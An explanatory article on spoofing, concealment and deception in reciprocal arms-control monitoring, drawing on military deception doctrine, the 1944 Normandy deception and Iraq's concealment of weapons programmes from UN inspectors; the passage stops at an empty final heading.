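# Spoofing, Concealment and Deception in Reciprocal Monitoring

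## What is reciprocal monitoring, and where can it be deceived?

Reciprocal monitoring is an arrangement in which parties with no authority above them watch one another, usually to check that they all keep to agreed limits. The party being observed is called the host and the observer is called the monitor, so every party is both. The best-documented cases come from nuclear arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, counted each other's missiles for half a century. Ships that broadcast their positions to one another have a similar arrangement.

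Inspections imposed by a stronger power or an international body run in only one direction. The UN inspectors who searched Iraq after 1991 answered to the Security Council, and Iraq had no inspectors to send in return. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), accordingly covers bilateral treaties and inspections mandated by the Security Council in separate chapters. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the nuclear programmes of states that have renounced nuclear weapons, but those states get no matching right to inspect the nuclear powers.

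No reciprocal treaty now limits the largest nuclear arsenals. New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on nuclear risks on 19 November, but their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

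### Watching and judging

People often use "monitoring" and "verification" interchangeably. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring, the gathering of data relevant to an obligation, from verification, which involves a political-level judgement on whether a party is complying with it. A UN expert panel, whose definition appears in UNIDIR's *Arms Control Verification*, used "verification" to cover collection, analysis and judgement. The stricter distinction suits the study of deception better, because a cheat can corrupt the data, or leave the data alone and try to influence the judgement.

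Monitoring cannot provide certainty. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, argue that parties settle for "sufficient" confidence, and that what counts as sufficient is political. According to NTI's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the American test in the past was whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. That test gets harder to pass as limits fall, because hiding an extra tenth matters much more on top of 100 warheads than on top of 4,000.

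A monitor also has to check the host's declaration both for correctness, by confirming that each listed item is where the host says it is, and for completeness, by looking for unlisted items that could be anywhere in the country. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991 exposed a gap in IAEA safeguards, which had until then concentrated on declared material in declared facilities.

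States do much of this work with national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors that they use to check a treaty without entering the other side's territory. The phrase dates from a 1972 US-Soviet treaty, and none of the treaties that used it in the following decade defined it. *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that the United States avoided a definition because some of the sensors were secret, and an incomplete list might have left the unlisted ones without the treaty's protection.

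Treaties of this kind forbid a host to obstruct legitimate monitoring. The opening chapter of SIPRI's *Verification* notes, however, that camouflage and deception remain legitimate countermeasures against intelligence-gathering that the treaty does not protect. Because of this vagueness, a tarpaulin over a missile may be a violation or routine military secrecy.

### Ten launchers

Suppose two states, Eastland and Westland, have agreed to keep no more than ten missile launchers each. All the launchers are underground silos, and each side has given the other a list of their locations. Eastland secretly decides to have twelve.

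Several steps separate Eastland's decision from any consequence. Digging and loading two silos leaves an observable trace, meaning anything a sensor can pick up, such as heat, shape, vibration, radiation or traffic. A sensor records the trace, a data channel carries the record to Westland, and an analyst interprets it. Westland's government then judges whether Eastland has broken the agreement and chooses a response. Eastland can try to disrupt any of these steps.

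Deception might begin with the physical traces that an activity leaves. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes an American Minuteman silo as about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres across. Digging one therefore produces some 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Loading a missile into the silo takes cranes and support vehicles, and an American laboratory estimated that the job would take about 12 hours for one large Russian missile. Concealment means keeping these traces from being observed or recognised. Eastland, for example, could put a roof over the pit and truck the earth away by night. A decoy is a false object or activity that the host wants the monitor to see and take for real, such as an inflatable missile that makes an empty silo look loaded.

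Some sensors are much easier to interfere with than others. Eastland could actively interfere with a photographic satellite only by attacking it, which SIPRI likens to firing on a ship in international waters. Listening to the radio readings from a missile test is much easier to defeat, because Eastland can use jamming or encryption. Because a satellite's orbit is predictable, Eastland can also load missiles while the satellite is out of view. Morić and Korda propose looking more often than once per loading operation.

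Westland has installed a camera at the gate of Eastland's missile factory. Eastland's staff walk past it every day and may try to tamper with it by altering the equipment, its software or its seals. Tampering is one way of spoofing a sensor, which means causing the sensor or its data to give false information.

The host can also deceive the other side through the data channel, without touching the camera. In a replay, Eastland sends old, genuine footage as though it were live, so Westland sees last Tuesday's empty road while a missile leaves the factory. Forged data depict an event that never happened. Both are hardest to rule out where the host runs the equipment and the cable. Mayhew and colleagues make this point about remote monitoring in general, which depends on the integrity of data in the host's custody.

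The host's own paperwork is also a data channel. Eastland can declare ten silos when it has twelve, or describe the loading of a missile as maintenance. One such lie may be impossible to disprove. Morić and Korda rely on accumulated evidence, since a silo field that needs "maintenance" abnormally often starts to look suspicious even if no single visit does.

The analyst must then distinguish silos from other large excavations. Suppose Westland's satellites photograph 1,000 big construction sites in Eastland, two of which are silos. A screening method that catches 90 per cent of silos and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other sites will probably find both silos but also produce about 20 false alarms, so a flagged site has roughly a one in twelve chance of being a silo. A stricter method might wrongly flag only 0.2 per cent of other sites, or about two, but if it catches only half the silos, it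 will on average miss one of Eastland's two. SIPRI calls this trade-off between false alarms and missed silos unavoidable. Eastland can exploit either method, by digging decoy pits to overwhelm the sensitive one with false alarms or by making its real silos look slightly unusual so that the strict one misses them.

Analysts normally guard against deception by comparing sources, since a single source can rarely identify a violation beyond doubt. The comparison helps only if the sources fail independently. A sheet of painted canvas may hide a pit from an optical camera but not from a radar satellite, whereas a factory building over the pit hides it from both. The second case is a common failure, in which one disguise defeats several sensors at once and their agreement proves little.

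Even a good analyst can often give only a probability. In SIPRI's example, a treaty forbids changes of more than 5 per cent in the weight a missile can carry, but the available techniques might detect such a change with only about 50 per cent confidence. Somebody then has to decide what a 50 per cent chance of a violation means, which SIPRI regards as very much a political process. Westland could ask Eastland for an explanation, a step that SIPRI thought excellent and too little used. Eastland can answer truthfully, lie, or obstruct by delaying inspectors, refusing access or prolonging consultations. Obstruction leaves the judges short of evidence while time passes, and it does not require a convincing false picture.

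Westland could respond with anything from silence to leaving the treaty. It might stay silent because a public accusation may reveal how good the satellites are.

SIPRI held that a state can interfere with or spoof any monitoring technique if it will accept the burdens and risks, so what matters is how great these are for Eastland. Eastland has to keep two silos hidden through construction, loading and years of upkeep, while Westland may need only one clear observation. Morić and Korda think large-scale silo building is now nearly impossible to conceal, citing the hundreds of new silos that analysts outside government found in northern China within two months in 2021. That example is strong evidence about hundreds of silos but weaker evidence about two, and known discoveries don't show how many silos went undetected. Morić and Korda accept that smaller deceptions would remain possible, and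 they are unsure whether analysts can tell a loaded silo from an empty one using commercial satellites.

### What reciprocity changes

The description so far would also fit a UN inspectorate. But Westland is a rival with ten silos of its own, which changes the problem in several ways.

Westland's engineers know how they would hide an eleventh launcher, so they know where to look for Eastland's. But relying on this knowledge can lead them to miss tricks they would never have thought of, and to suspect Eastland of everything they would consider trying themselves.

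Westland is also subject to whatever rules it proposes. Mayhew and colleagues observe that verification "is never one-sided", and that each party therefore limits how intrusive it can be. For example, an up-to-date list of silo locations that helps a monitor count silos would also help an enemy target them. Past treaties handled this by forbidding any inspection activity they did not expressly allow. A cheating party can use such a rule to hide violations, even though the honest party helped write it for good reasons.

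The same conflict affects the instruments. Before Westland relies on the factory camera, it will want authentication, the monitor's check that equipment and data are genuine and unaltered. Eastland will want certification, the host's check that the equipment is safe and is not being used to spy. Each side would like to examine the camera in private, and each has reason to worry about what the other did to it during its turn.

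A suspected party can also refuse inspection. A state that does this under imposed inspection defies the body that sent the inspectors, which may be able to punish it. Between equals, the other side usually responds by refusing inspection too, and then neither can inspect the other. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the United States followed with countermeasures of its own. Morić and Korda argue that a refusal to cooperate or clarify is a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors usually find, since inspections rarely uncover direct violations. But the sign is ambiguous, because a state may also refuse out of anger or to gain leverage in another dispute. Morić and Korda also report that in January 2025, nearly two years after the suspension, the US government still judged with high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on any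 large scale.

Finally, the monitor itself can lie. Westland might falsely accuse Eastland to excuse its own extra silos or to get out of an agreement it no longer wants. Eastland would find this hard to rebut because it would have to prove that no hidden silo exists anywhere, which is the completeness problem again. Westland can also say that its evidence is too secret to show. Morić and Korda see commercial satellite images as a partial answer, because a government can publish them without exposing its own satellites.

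Even sincere accusations can destroy an agreement. The treaty banning intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and their joint commission failed to settle the matter. Mayhew and colleagues blame the parties in large part for not using the commission fully. Better sensors might not have saved the treaty, since Podvig and Woolf (2019) find in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control* that such disputes are often about politics rather than technical questions.

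Generative AI has made convincing false images, video and sensor readings easy to produce, but Eastland must still get rid of 1,100 cubic metres of earth for each silo it digs. A fake picture does not alter the images from Westland's own satellite unless Eastland can get into the satellite's data. It might be more effective in a channel that Eastland controls, or in front of a parliament that cannot check where an image came from. Software can also help the analyst, and Morić and Korda describe algorithms that count and classify aircraft in radar images. Which links in the monitoring chain does easier fabrication weaken?

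## What does military doctrine teach about hiding and faking?

Most of the theory of deception comes from war. In a 1982 paper, Barton Whaley, an American scholar of military surprise, divided deception into six methods. Three hide something real and three show something false. John LeHockey, a major in the US Marine Corps, explained the scheme in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989). EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project on disinformation, has used Whaley's paper to classify modern propaganda.

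Masking makes the real thing invisible or blends it into its surroundings. Before its ground attack on Iraqi forces in 1991, the American-led coalition moved about 100,000 troops and 20,000 vehicles west from the coast. Air and artillery strikes had left the Iraqis able to see only what the coalition wanted, according to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Operations Security and Deception* (2020). Repackaging disguises the real thing as something else. In the First World War, armed "mystery ships" posed as freighters, let submarines torpedo them, and uncovered their guns when the submarines surfaced. Dazzling leaves the real thing detectable but confuses the observer. German jamming in February 1942 fits this description. It made British coastal radar almost useless while three German warships escaped from the French port of Brest. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception*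 (2019), the Germans had jammed the radar at the same time every day until its operators blamed the interference on the atmosphere.

Mimicking makes one thing imitate another. Over North Vietnam, American F-4 fighters used electronic disguise to pass for slower F-105s on a bombing run, and seven of the enemy fighters that took the bait fell in 12 minutes. Inventing creates something new, such as the fictitious army that General George Patton commanded in England in 1944. Decoying diverts attention to a misleading alternative. While the coalition moved west in 1991, US Marines prepared in front of the news media for a landing from the Persian Gulf that never came. (A rubber tank, which most people would call a decoy, counts as inventing in this scheme.)

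Whaley thought masking was the best way to hide something, repackaging the next best, and dazzling a last resort. For faking, he ranked mimicking first, then inventing, then decoying. Eastland, the imaginary state with two secret silos, would probably use the hiding methods in the same order. It would first try to keep Westland from seeing the pits. If that failed, it could make them look like factory foundations, and failing that, it could dig so many other pits that Westland could not tell which ones were for the silos.

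### Confusing the enemy or misleading it

Deceptions also differ in how they affect the victim's beliefs. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) distinguishes ambiguity-increasing deception, which leaves the victim unsure what to believe, from misleading deception, which makes one wrong answer attractive.

A confused commander tends to wait for more information or to spread forces thinly over every possibility. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies threatened to invade Scandinavia, Italy, several parts of France and the eastern Mediterranean, which helped keep German troops in Norway and the Balkans. A misled commander prepares confidently for the wrong event. Whaley wrote that German deception in 1941 made Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". Germany explained its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise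 linked to an invasion of Britain, and encouraged Stalin's belief that an ultimatum would come before any attack.

Deception that misleads the victim offers more than deception that only confuses, but it is harder to achieve. Prudent commanders keep some forces ready for other possibilities, and Daniel and colleagues found that attempts to mislead often only confuse the victim.

Either effect could help a state that is cheating on a treaty. If its rival will act only on firm proof, the state just needs to confuse it, because a rival that is 50 per cent sure will do nothing. But if doubt alone would lead the rival to build more missiles, the state has to convince it that nothing is wrong.

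### What the manuals advise

American and NATO doctrine on deception both start with the enemy decision-maker. The U.S. Army treats that person as the target and the enemy's sensors and analysts as routes to the target. It also insists that the false belief must cause the target to act or refrain from acting.

Dudley Clarke, Britain's most experienced deception planner in the Second World War, learned in Abyssinia that making an enemy believe something false doesn't ensure it will act as you want. His general wanted the Italians to expect an attack from the south so that they would move troops away from the north. The Italians did expect it, but they pulled back in the south and sent the troops they could spare to the north, where the British planned to attack. After that, Clarke asked generals what they wanted the enemy to do rather than what they wanted it to think.

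Both doctrines also advise planners to reinforce what the enemy already believes, which is usually easier than changing its mind. American manuals call this Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general who in 1862 encouraged his opponent's mistaken belief that he faced a larger army.

The enemy must also be able to check the false story. An Allied planner concluded in 1944 that the enemy would act on a report only if at least one other source confirmed it. NATO accordingly wants stories that the enemy's own intelligence collectors can verify in the time available. Central planning keeps the parts of the deception consistent. Without it, one unit might jam the receivers that another is sending false radio traffic to.

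The U.S. Army names one problem of deception after R. V. Jones, a British scientist who worked in wartime intelligence. Each extra channel open to the enemy makes deception harder because it may carry the truth, but the false story becomes more believable as the deceiver controls more channels.

Britain withdrew the NATO publication on 1 April 2026 because it was no longer current, according to the British government's page for it. The advice is much older, and wartime planners on both sides had reached similar conclusions by 1950.

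The Russian idea of *maskirovka* combines hiding and faking, whereas NATO treats camouflage, the protection of secrets and deception as related but separate activities. The word means disguise or camouflage, but Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, cite a description of it as the creation of a false reality to conceal the truth. According to work summarised by Daniel and colleagues, the Soviets also used false war scares and tried to make their forces look stronger than they were. A monitor looking for hidden weapons may therefore also find evidence of weapons that do not exist.

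### Normandy, 1944

The Allies could not hide that they were going to invade France. They wanted Germany to expect the main landing at the Pas de Calais, where the crossing is shorter, and to keep strong forces there even after Allied troops had landed in Normandy.

Hitler and his senior advisers already thought Calais was the most likely landing site, and the Allies knew this from reconnaissance and intercepted messages. The Allies therefore had to strengthen an existing belief rather than create a new one. They also had to look capable of a second landing. In 1943 they had simulated an invasion across the Channel, but German intelligence dismissed it because the forces in Britain seemed too small. In 1944 the Allies had 35 to 40 divisions available for the crossing, so they invented a force twice that size. Patton's fictitious army had fake loading docks, support facilities and radio traffic.

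Germany had few ways to check any of this. Britain is an island, German reconnaissance flights had declined, and the British had turned the whole German spy network in England, so its agents reported what the British wanted. German analysts made a common mistake on a very large scale by treating these agents as separate sources that confirmed one another, when the same deceivers stood behind them all. German spymasters also earned more when their agents did well, so they had reason to overlook mistakes. In the Mediterranean, where independent German agents kept sending their own observations, British deception was less precise and predictable.

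The British could also find out what the Germans believed, because ULTRA, the secret reading of enciphered German messages, let them see how Hitler and his staff were reacting. The Allies had expected the Calais story to collapse once the size of the Normandy landing became clear. When evidence mounted that the Germans still expected a second landing, the Allies kept up the deception, and powerful German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after the Normandy landing. Without such feedback, the deceivers might have dropped the story while it was still working, or continued it after the Germans had seen through it.

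The deception only partly fooled the Germans, who kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. Daniel and colleagues put the Germans about three-quarters of the way from utter confusion to total misdirection. Nobody can know how long the troops would have stayed at Calais without the deception, since the Germans had expected a landing there before it began. R. F. Hesketh, whose group helped to run the operation, warned against taking too much credit, recalling Aesop's fly, which sat on the axle of a chariot and thought it was raising all the dust.

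### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

Battlefield decoys often serve only to draw fire. Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks and guns in Kosovo in 1999, and NATO and its critics later disagreed about how many real vehicles the bombing had destroyed. Pilots' reports could not settle the number, because a hit on a dummy can look much like a hit on a tank from several kilometres up. Somebody has to examine the wreck to tell the difference, and the owner may have removed it by then.

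According to Ryan and Singer, Russia launches dozens of decoy drones at Ukraine almost every night to overwhelm the air defences and obscure the real targets. The Ukrainians have used sound to fake the presence of soldiers. Before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, their drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices. The number of decoys launched is only a rough guide to their value, because it does not show how many the defenders shot at, and each army has reasons to exaggerate its own success.

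A battlefield trick may not work for long. New America, the think tank that published Ryan and Singer's report, found that tactics in Ukraine change every two to three months. But a decoy that costs less than the missile that destroys it can pay for itself in minutes. A dummy silo takes up only some of a treaty monitor's analyst time, and the analysts can look again next month.

### From weeks to years

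Daniel and colleagues found that deception in war almost always brings some advantage. The U.S. Naval Institute article cites an analysis of 93 cases in which the chance of victory was 93 per cent with surprise and 50 per cent without it. These figures probably overstate the benefit of deception, because the side that achieves surprise has often chosen when to attack and may win for other reasons.

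More importantly, a wartime deception only has to last until the enemy has made one decision. Almost all deceptions are eventually discovered, but by then the deceiver may already have won. NATO wants the enemy to have enough time to collect and interpret false information, but too little to analyse it thoroughly. By contrast, Westland would have years to study Eastland's silo fields.

Suppose a hidden silo has a 2 per cent chance of being discovered each month. It would have a 97 per cent chance of staying hidden for six weeks, which is how long the German forces waited at Calais. Its chance of staying hidden would fall to about 30 per cent over five years (0.98 to the power of 60) and about 9 per cent over ten years.

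This calculation assumes that each month gives Westland an independent chance of finding the silo. But if the silo is under a roof and Westland has only cameras, the sixtieth photograph may show no more than the first. Repeated looks help most when something changes, for example when Westland adds a radar satellite or rechecks old images after a tip-off.

Frequent observation can even dull a monitor's attention. Egypt mobilised its reservists 23 times before it attacked Israel in 1973, and the false alarms gave the Israelis a false sense of security. Soviet troops held "exercises" near the Czechoslovak border for most of the summer of 1968 before they invaded. Eastland might likewise do so much maintenance at its silos that loading a missile would look routine, though the maintenance could itself arouse suspicion.

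Eastland would also control far less of what its rival sees than the British did in 1944, since it does not run Westland's satellites. LeHockey argued that more surveillance can help a deceiver by opening more channels for a false story. This is a danger mainly in channels that the host can influence. A deception can last a long time when the deceiver controls the whole channel. German intelligence ran all the Allied agents in Holland for several years. The British were fooled even though they were doing the same thing to Germany, so a monitor's own experience of deception is a weak defence.

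Eastland would find feedback harder to get without something like ULTRA, but it could still get some. British planners also learned what worried the Germans from the questions that German spymasters sent to their agents. Similarly, if Westland asks for an explanation of a particular building, it reveals what it has noticed. If it accepts the answer and stops asking, Eastland may conclude that the story has worked.

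The advice to reinforce existing beliefs also works differently in peacetime. A rival that expects cheating will be hard to reassure, but some governments have reasons to want reassurance. The United States accepted India's repeated assurances that its nuclear research was peaceful, because this allowed nuclear sales to continue. India then exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Daniel and colleagues take this case from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter to show how deception can gradually become self-deception.

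Insiders are also a problem for the host, as they were for Iraq when it hid weapons work from UN inspectors. The U.S. Army tells planners to limit knowledge of a deception to those who need it. But building and maintaining two secret silos requires diggers, drivers, crane operators and missile crews, and over the years some of them will retire, quarrel with their superiors or leave the country. Eastland could tell the diggers they were building a warehouse, but the missile crews would know what the silos were for. Software might help planners keep the cover story consistent, but it would not stop a crew member from talking.

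Still, a leak does not always end a deception. Dozens of clues to the German invasion reached the Soviet Union in 1941, and Stalin apparently dismissed them as Allied provocation. Daniel and colleagues also cite a survey of ten cases in which valuable secrets seemed to fall into an adversary's hands. The recipients believed all five of the leaks that were planted but dismissed four of the five genuine ones as too good to be true. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that an honest defector from Eastland might struggle to convince Westland. Westland would at least have time to point a satellite at the place the defector named.

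## How did Iraq deceive UN inspectors, and why did it keep obstructing them?

For over four years after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid much of its weapons work from inspectors who had the right to go anywhere in the country without notice. Security Council Resolution 687, passed on 3 April 1991, ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also made the lifting of economic sanctions depend on Iraq's disarmament. The Council made the IAEA responsible for nuclear disarmament and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the other weapons.

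### False declarations and a truck chase

Iraq had 15 days to list what it possessed. It declared only some of its missiles and chemical weapons and omitted its nuclear weapons and biological programmes, according to the 2004 report of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. Iraq had already begun hiding its work by then. A document dated 4 April 1991, one day after the resolution, contains orders from a "high-level committee" on how Al Atheer, a plant for designing a nuclear weapon, should disguise its work. Inspectors obtained the document only in 1995. UNSCOM described it in a briefing that the Center for Nonproliferation Studies later published as *Iraq Concealment* (2008).

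Iraq had years of practice at deceiving satellites. Its officials knew roughly what US satellites could see because the United States had shared images with Iraq during the Iran-Iraq war in the 1980s. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996) describes how Iraq used this knowledge at its uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Engineers built the plant without a security fence or visible power supply, and powered it through an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away. This was masking in Whaley's scheme. When inspectors arrived, Iraq turned to repackaging and called the plant a transformer testing facility.

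Tarmiya used calutrons, giant electromagnets that separate uranium isotopes by weight. The method dated from the 1940s, and few American analysts knew what the equipment looked like. Analysts had seen large saucer-shaped objects in satellite images but could not identify them until June 1991, when a human source helped the IAEA's inspectors recognise them as the magnets.

Iraq was by then moving the calutrons around on flatbed trucks. Inspectors glimpsed them at the Abu Ghraib barracks, but the Iraqis kept the team out until the trucks had gone. American satellites tracked the trucks to a military depot in Fallujah, and UNSCOM's headquarters in New York passed the location to the team. On 28 June the inspectors arrived as the trucks were pulling out. They chased the trucks and took photographs while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq declared a nuclear programme nine days later.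 Iraq had been working on enrichment since 1982, but its denial to the UN had lasted less than three months.

The new declaration was also incomplete. Iraq had a separate programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges, which traces of uranium at its Rashdiya laboratory could have revealed. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge research, later described stripping the building to its frame, removing the topsoil and building an exact replica without the traces. His account appears in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on Saddam Hussein's recordings of his own meetings. Iraq also had decoys. In July 1991 American satellites spotted what looked like undeclared Scud missiles at a military base. Inspectors found that they were dummies and destroyed them so that nobody would count them again.

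### Who ran the concealment

Saddam's son Qusay and son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who controlled Iraq's weapons industry, directed the early concealment. They relied heavily on two bodies whose main job was to keep Saddam alive and in power. The Special Security Organization protected Saddam and watched the army for disloyalty. It passed instructions to the Special Republican Guard, an elite force that hid missiles, enrichment equipment and technical documents.

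In April and May 1991, weapons factories gave their most important papers to security officers, who trucked them to a meeting point in Baghdad and handed over the loaded trucks. Some nuclear documents went back and forth across western Iraq in a railway carriage. Others sat in an officer's house and later in a safe house near the presidential palace. The Guard moved metal for centrifuges on civilian trucks. UNSCOM later found no records of one large movement of vehicles, because convoys under Special Security's control could pass checkpoints without papers.

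Iraq also worked hard to learn where the inspectors were going. This was easy in 1991, because inspectors often named a site 24 hours ahead. The Iraqis removed what they wanted to hide and could bring it back after the visit. As the inspectors became more careful, the Iraqi Intelligence Service bugged their hotel rooms, tapped their telephones and tried to recruit them. Iraqi escorts carried radio interception equipment in their cars. When the Special Security officer travelling with a team worked out its destination, he warned the site by walkie-talkie in a prearranged code. Inspectors who needed a helicopter had to give 15 hours' notice so that Iraq could stand down its air defences. Even when they reserved a deliberately large block of airspace, it gave Iraq a clue to their destination.

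Iraq reportedly had a spy interpreting for UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus. According to a German magazine report that Tucker cites, when Kamel met Ekeus after defecting in 1995, he recognised the interpreter as one of his own agents.

After 1992, inspectors repeatedly raided suspect sites and found nothing. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector writing in 1996, attributed this partly to Iraqi spying, and some sites did look as if someone had just cleared them out. But it later turned out that Iraq had destroyed most of its hidden weapons in 1991. Inspectors who found an empty site could not easily tell whether Iraq had just moved the weapons or had destroyed them years earlier.

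Iraqi officials used the inspectors' questions to try to work out what the UN knew, and then admitted only that. Iraq's declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments, which made the declarations nearly useless for checking those assessments. UNSCOM eventually stopped revealing everything it had found.

### The weapons Iraq destroyed in secret

The thoroughness of the first inspections surprised the Iraqi leadership. In July 1991 Saddam ordered Kamel to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. If the weapons no longer existed, the inspectors could not find them, and Iraq's false declarations would become roughly true.

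Iraq admitted the destruction in March 1992, eight months after it happened, but said it had kept no records. UNSCOM was trying to draw up a material balance, an account in which everything Iraq had made or imported equals everything it had used, lost, destroyed or still held. Iraq had just admitted to lying, but UNSCOM now had to rely on its word to record a large quantity of weapons as destroyed.

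That confession was also false. Iraq had used the destruction as cover for keeping some of the equipment. A Special Republican Guard major hid tools and parts for making Scud engines at his villa until the Guard collected them in March 1992. Iraq said that these items came from a batch of about ten truckloads that it had taken to Al Alam, a dry riverbed, for demolition. UNSCOM found that more than 100 vehicles had gathered there in the first week of July 1991. The vehicles left before any demolition began on 22 July, and UNSCOM could not find out where their loads went.

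UNSCOM was right that Iraq had held things back, and it reasonably feared it had found only some of them. But Iraq had destroyed most of the weapons themselves, and because it did so in secret, it could not prove this. Amir al-Sa'adi, a presidential adviser, later compared the harm to Iraq from the decision to destroy them secretly with the harm from invading Kuwait.

### Seventeen tons of growth medium

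Iraq hid its biological weapons programme for longer than it had denied having a nuclear one. Two weeks before the first biological inspection in August 1991, it demolished buildings at the Salman Pak laboratory, crushed a steel chamber used for aerosol tests and covered the site with fresh earth. It told UNSCOM that ten scientists had done purely defensive research. The inspectors suspected that Iraq was leaving people out, because its list had nobody between the directors and the technicians. They eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

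Iraq claimed that Al Hakam, a factory in the desert, made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. Its drying equipment could produce particles too fine to settle on crops but about the right size to lodge in human lungs. Many inspectors still doubted that it had made weapons, because it lacked the safety barriers that a Western laboratory would need, and they assumed that Iraq would protect its workers as their own countries would. Iraq later admitted producing thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin there.

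The best evidence came from Iraq's suppliers. Western companies' records showed that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria. UNSCOM could account for only 22 tons. Iraq said the other 17 had gone to four regional clinics for diagnosing patients, and that rioters had burned down all four. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of growth medium a year, so 17 tons would have lasted them about 85 years. Much of it was the wrong type for hospitals, and it had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, even though the medium spoils soon after a package is opened.

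Iraq could not destroy invoices in Europe the way it could bulldoze a laboratory. In May 1995 Kamel asked in a recorded meeting how Iraq could "close" the matter of the 17 tons. On 1 July, a little over four years after its original lie, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons.

### The chicken farm

Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995 after a family feud. He told UN inspectors and American intelligence about biological warheads for Scuds, a rushed attempt to build a nuclear weapon in 1990 and a network of illegal suppliers in Europe. Within about a week, Iraq's liaison office with the UN had listed the programmes he knew about and which of them Iraq had declared.

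Meanwhile, Qusay was worried about the documents in the safe house. The Iraq Survey Group reported that a Guard colonel took them to a farm and burned about a quarter of them over nearly two days. On new orders, the rest went by night to Kamel's chicken farm, where Iraqi officials invited Ekeus to see what they said Kamel had been hiding. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if somebody had thrown dirt over them to make them look old.

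Iraq had thus staged a false scene around genuine documents. The documents confirmed many of UNSCOM's suspicions, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq's leadership had run a concealment programme undetected for more than four years. UNSCOM's evidence about the growth medium had forced Iraq's first admission about its biological programme a month before Kamel fled. His defection then forced the admission that Iraq had loaded the agents into bombs and warheads. This order of events does not quite support the view, later taken by some American officials, that defectors rather than inspectors find weapons.

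A CIA review quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors* judged in hindsight that Iraq had genuinely tried to come clean at the farm while saving face, and that major concealment operations ended in 1995. At the time, however, the documents showed how good Iraq was at hiding things, which made its later declarations harder to believe. UNSCOM also learned in November 1995 that Iraq had been secretly trying to buy missile guidance equipment abroad.

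### Stand-offs, 1996 to 1998

UNSCOM now began to investigate the concealment itself. It searched more for documents than for weapons, and it went to the organisations that had hidden them, which also guarded Saddam.

In March 1996 Iraq held up a team of 43 inspectors five times in ten days. The team waited 18 hours outside a ministry in Baghdad, then found a burning incinerator inside. In June Iraq declared five elite military bases off limits, then gave way. In late 1997 it barred American inspectors and threatened to shoot down the U-2 reconnaissance aircraft that the United States was flying for UNSCOM. In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated special rules for visits to the presidential palaces.

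Two discoveries that summer ended what trust remained. In April 1997, UNSCOM had swabbed fragments of destroyed missile warheads to test for chemical residues, and laboratories found breakdown products of VX, a nerve agent. Iraq had said it never filled these warheads with chemical agents. If the laboratories were right, this false claim had gone undetected for about five years after Iraq admitted secretly destroying the warheads. An American laboratory confirmed the result in 1998, but French and Swiss tests were inconclusive. Iraq accused the Americans of tampering with the samples.

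In July 1998, seven years after Iraq's first declarations, inspectors searching the air force headquarters found a record of the chemical munitions that Iraq had used against Iran in the 1980s. The record cast doubt on the number of munitions that Iraq claimed to have destroyed. Iraqi officials snatched it back. The brigadier responsible went to prison for failing to hide it, although the inspectors had waited at the gate for more than an hour. The director of the liaison office later said that Iraq had feared lawsuits from Iran.

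Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections in August and halted monitoring in October. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned.

### What was left

Iraq allowed inspections to resume in November 2002, under a successor body. Inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before the American-led invasion in March 2003. They found missiles that flew somewhat farther than permitted, but no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

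The Iraq Survey Group then searched without obstruction from the Iraqi government. It confirmed chief inspector Hans Blix's assessment that there was no evidence of remaining weapons or significant programmes, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004). Charles Duelfer, who had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman and led the Survey Group in 2004, wrote that Iraq had no "militarily significant" stocks when the Americans arrived, a deliberate qualification (Duelfer 2010). Between 2004 and 2011, American forces recovered nearly 5,000 chemical munitions dating from the 1980s.

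The Survey Group believed that Saddam wanted to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. He had kept his scientists employed and told them to keep plans in their heads, but the searchers found no formal plan to restart them. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons* (2004), James Sutterlin, an expert on the inspections, objected that UN monitors would have stayed in Iraq after sanctions ended. A wish to rearm later may explain why Iraq protected its experts, but not why it risked air strikes to keep inspectors out of palaces that held no weapons.

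### Why the obstruction continued

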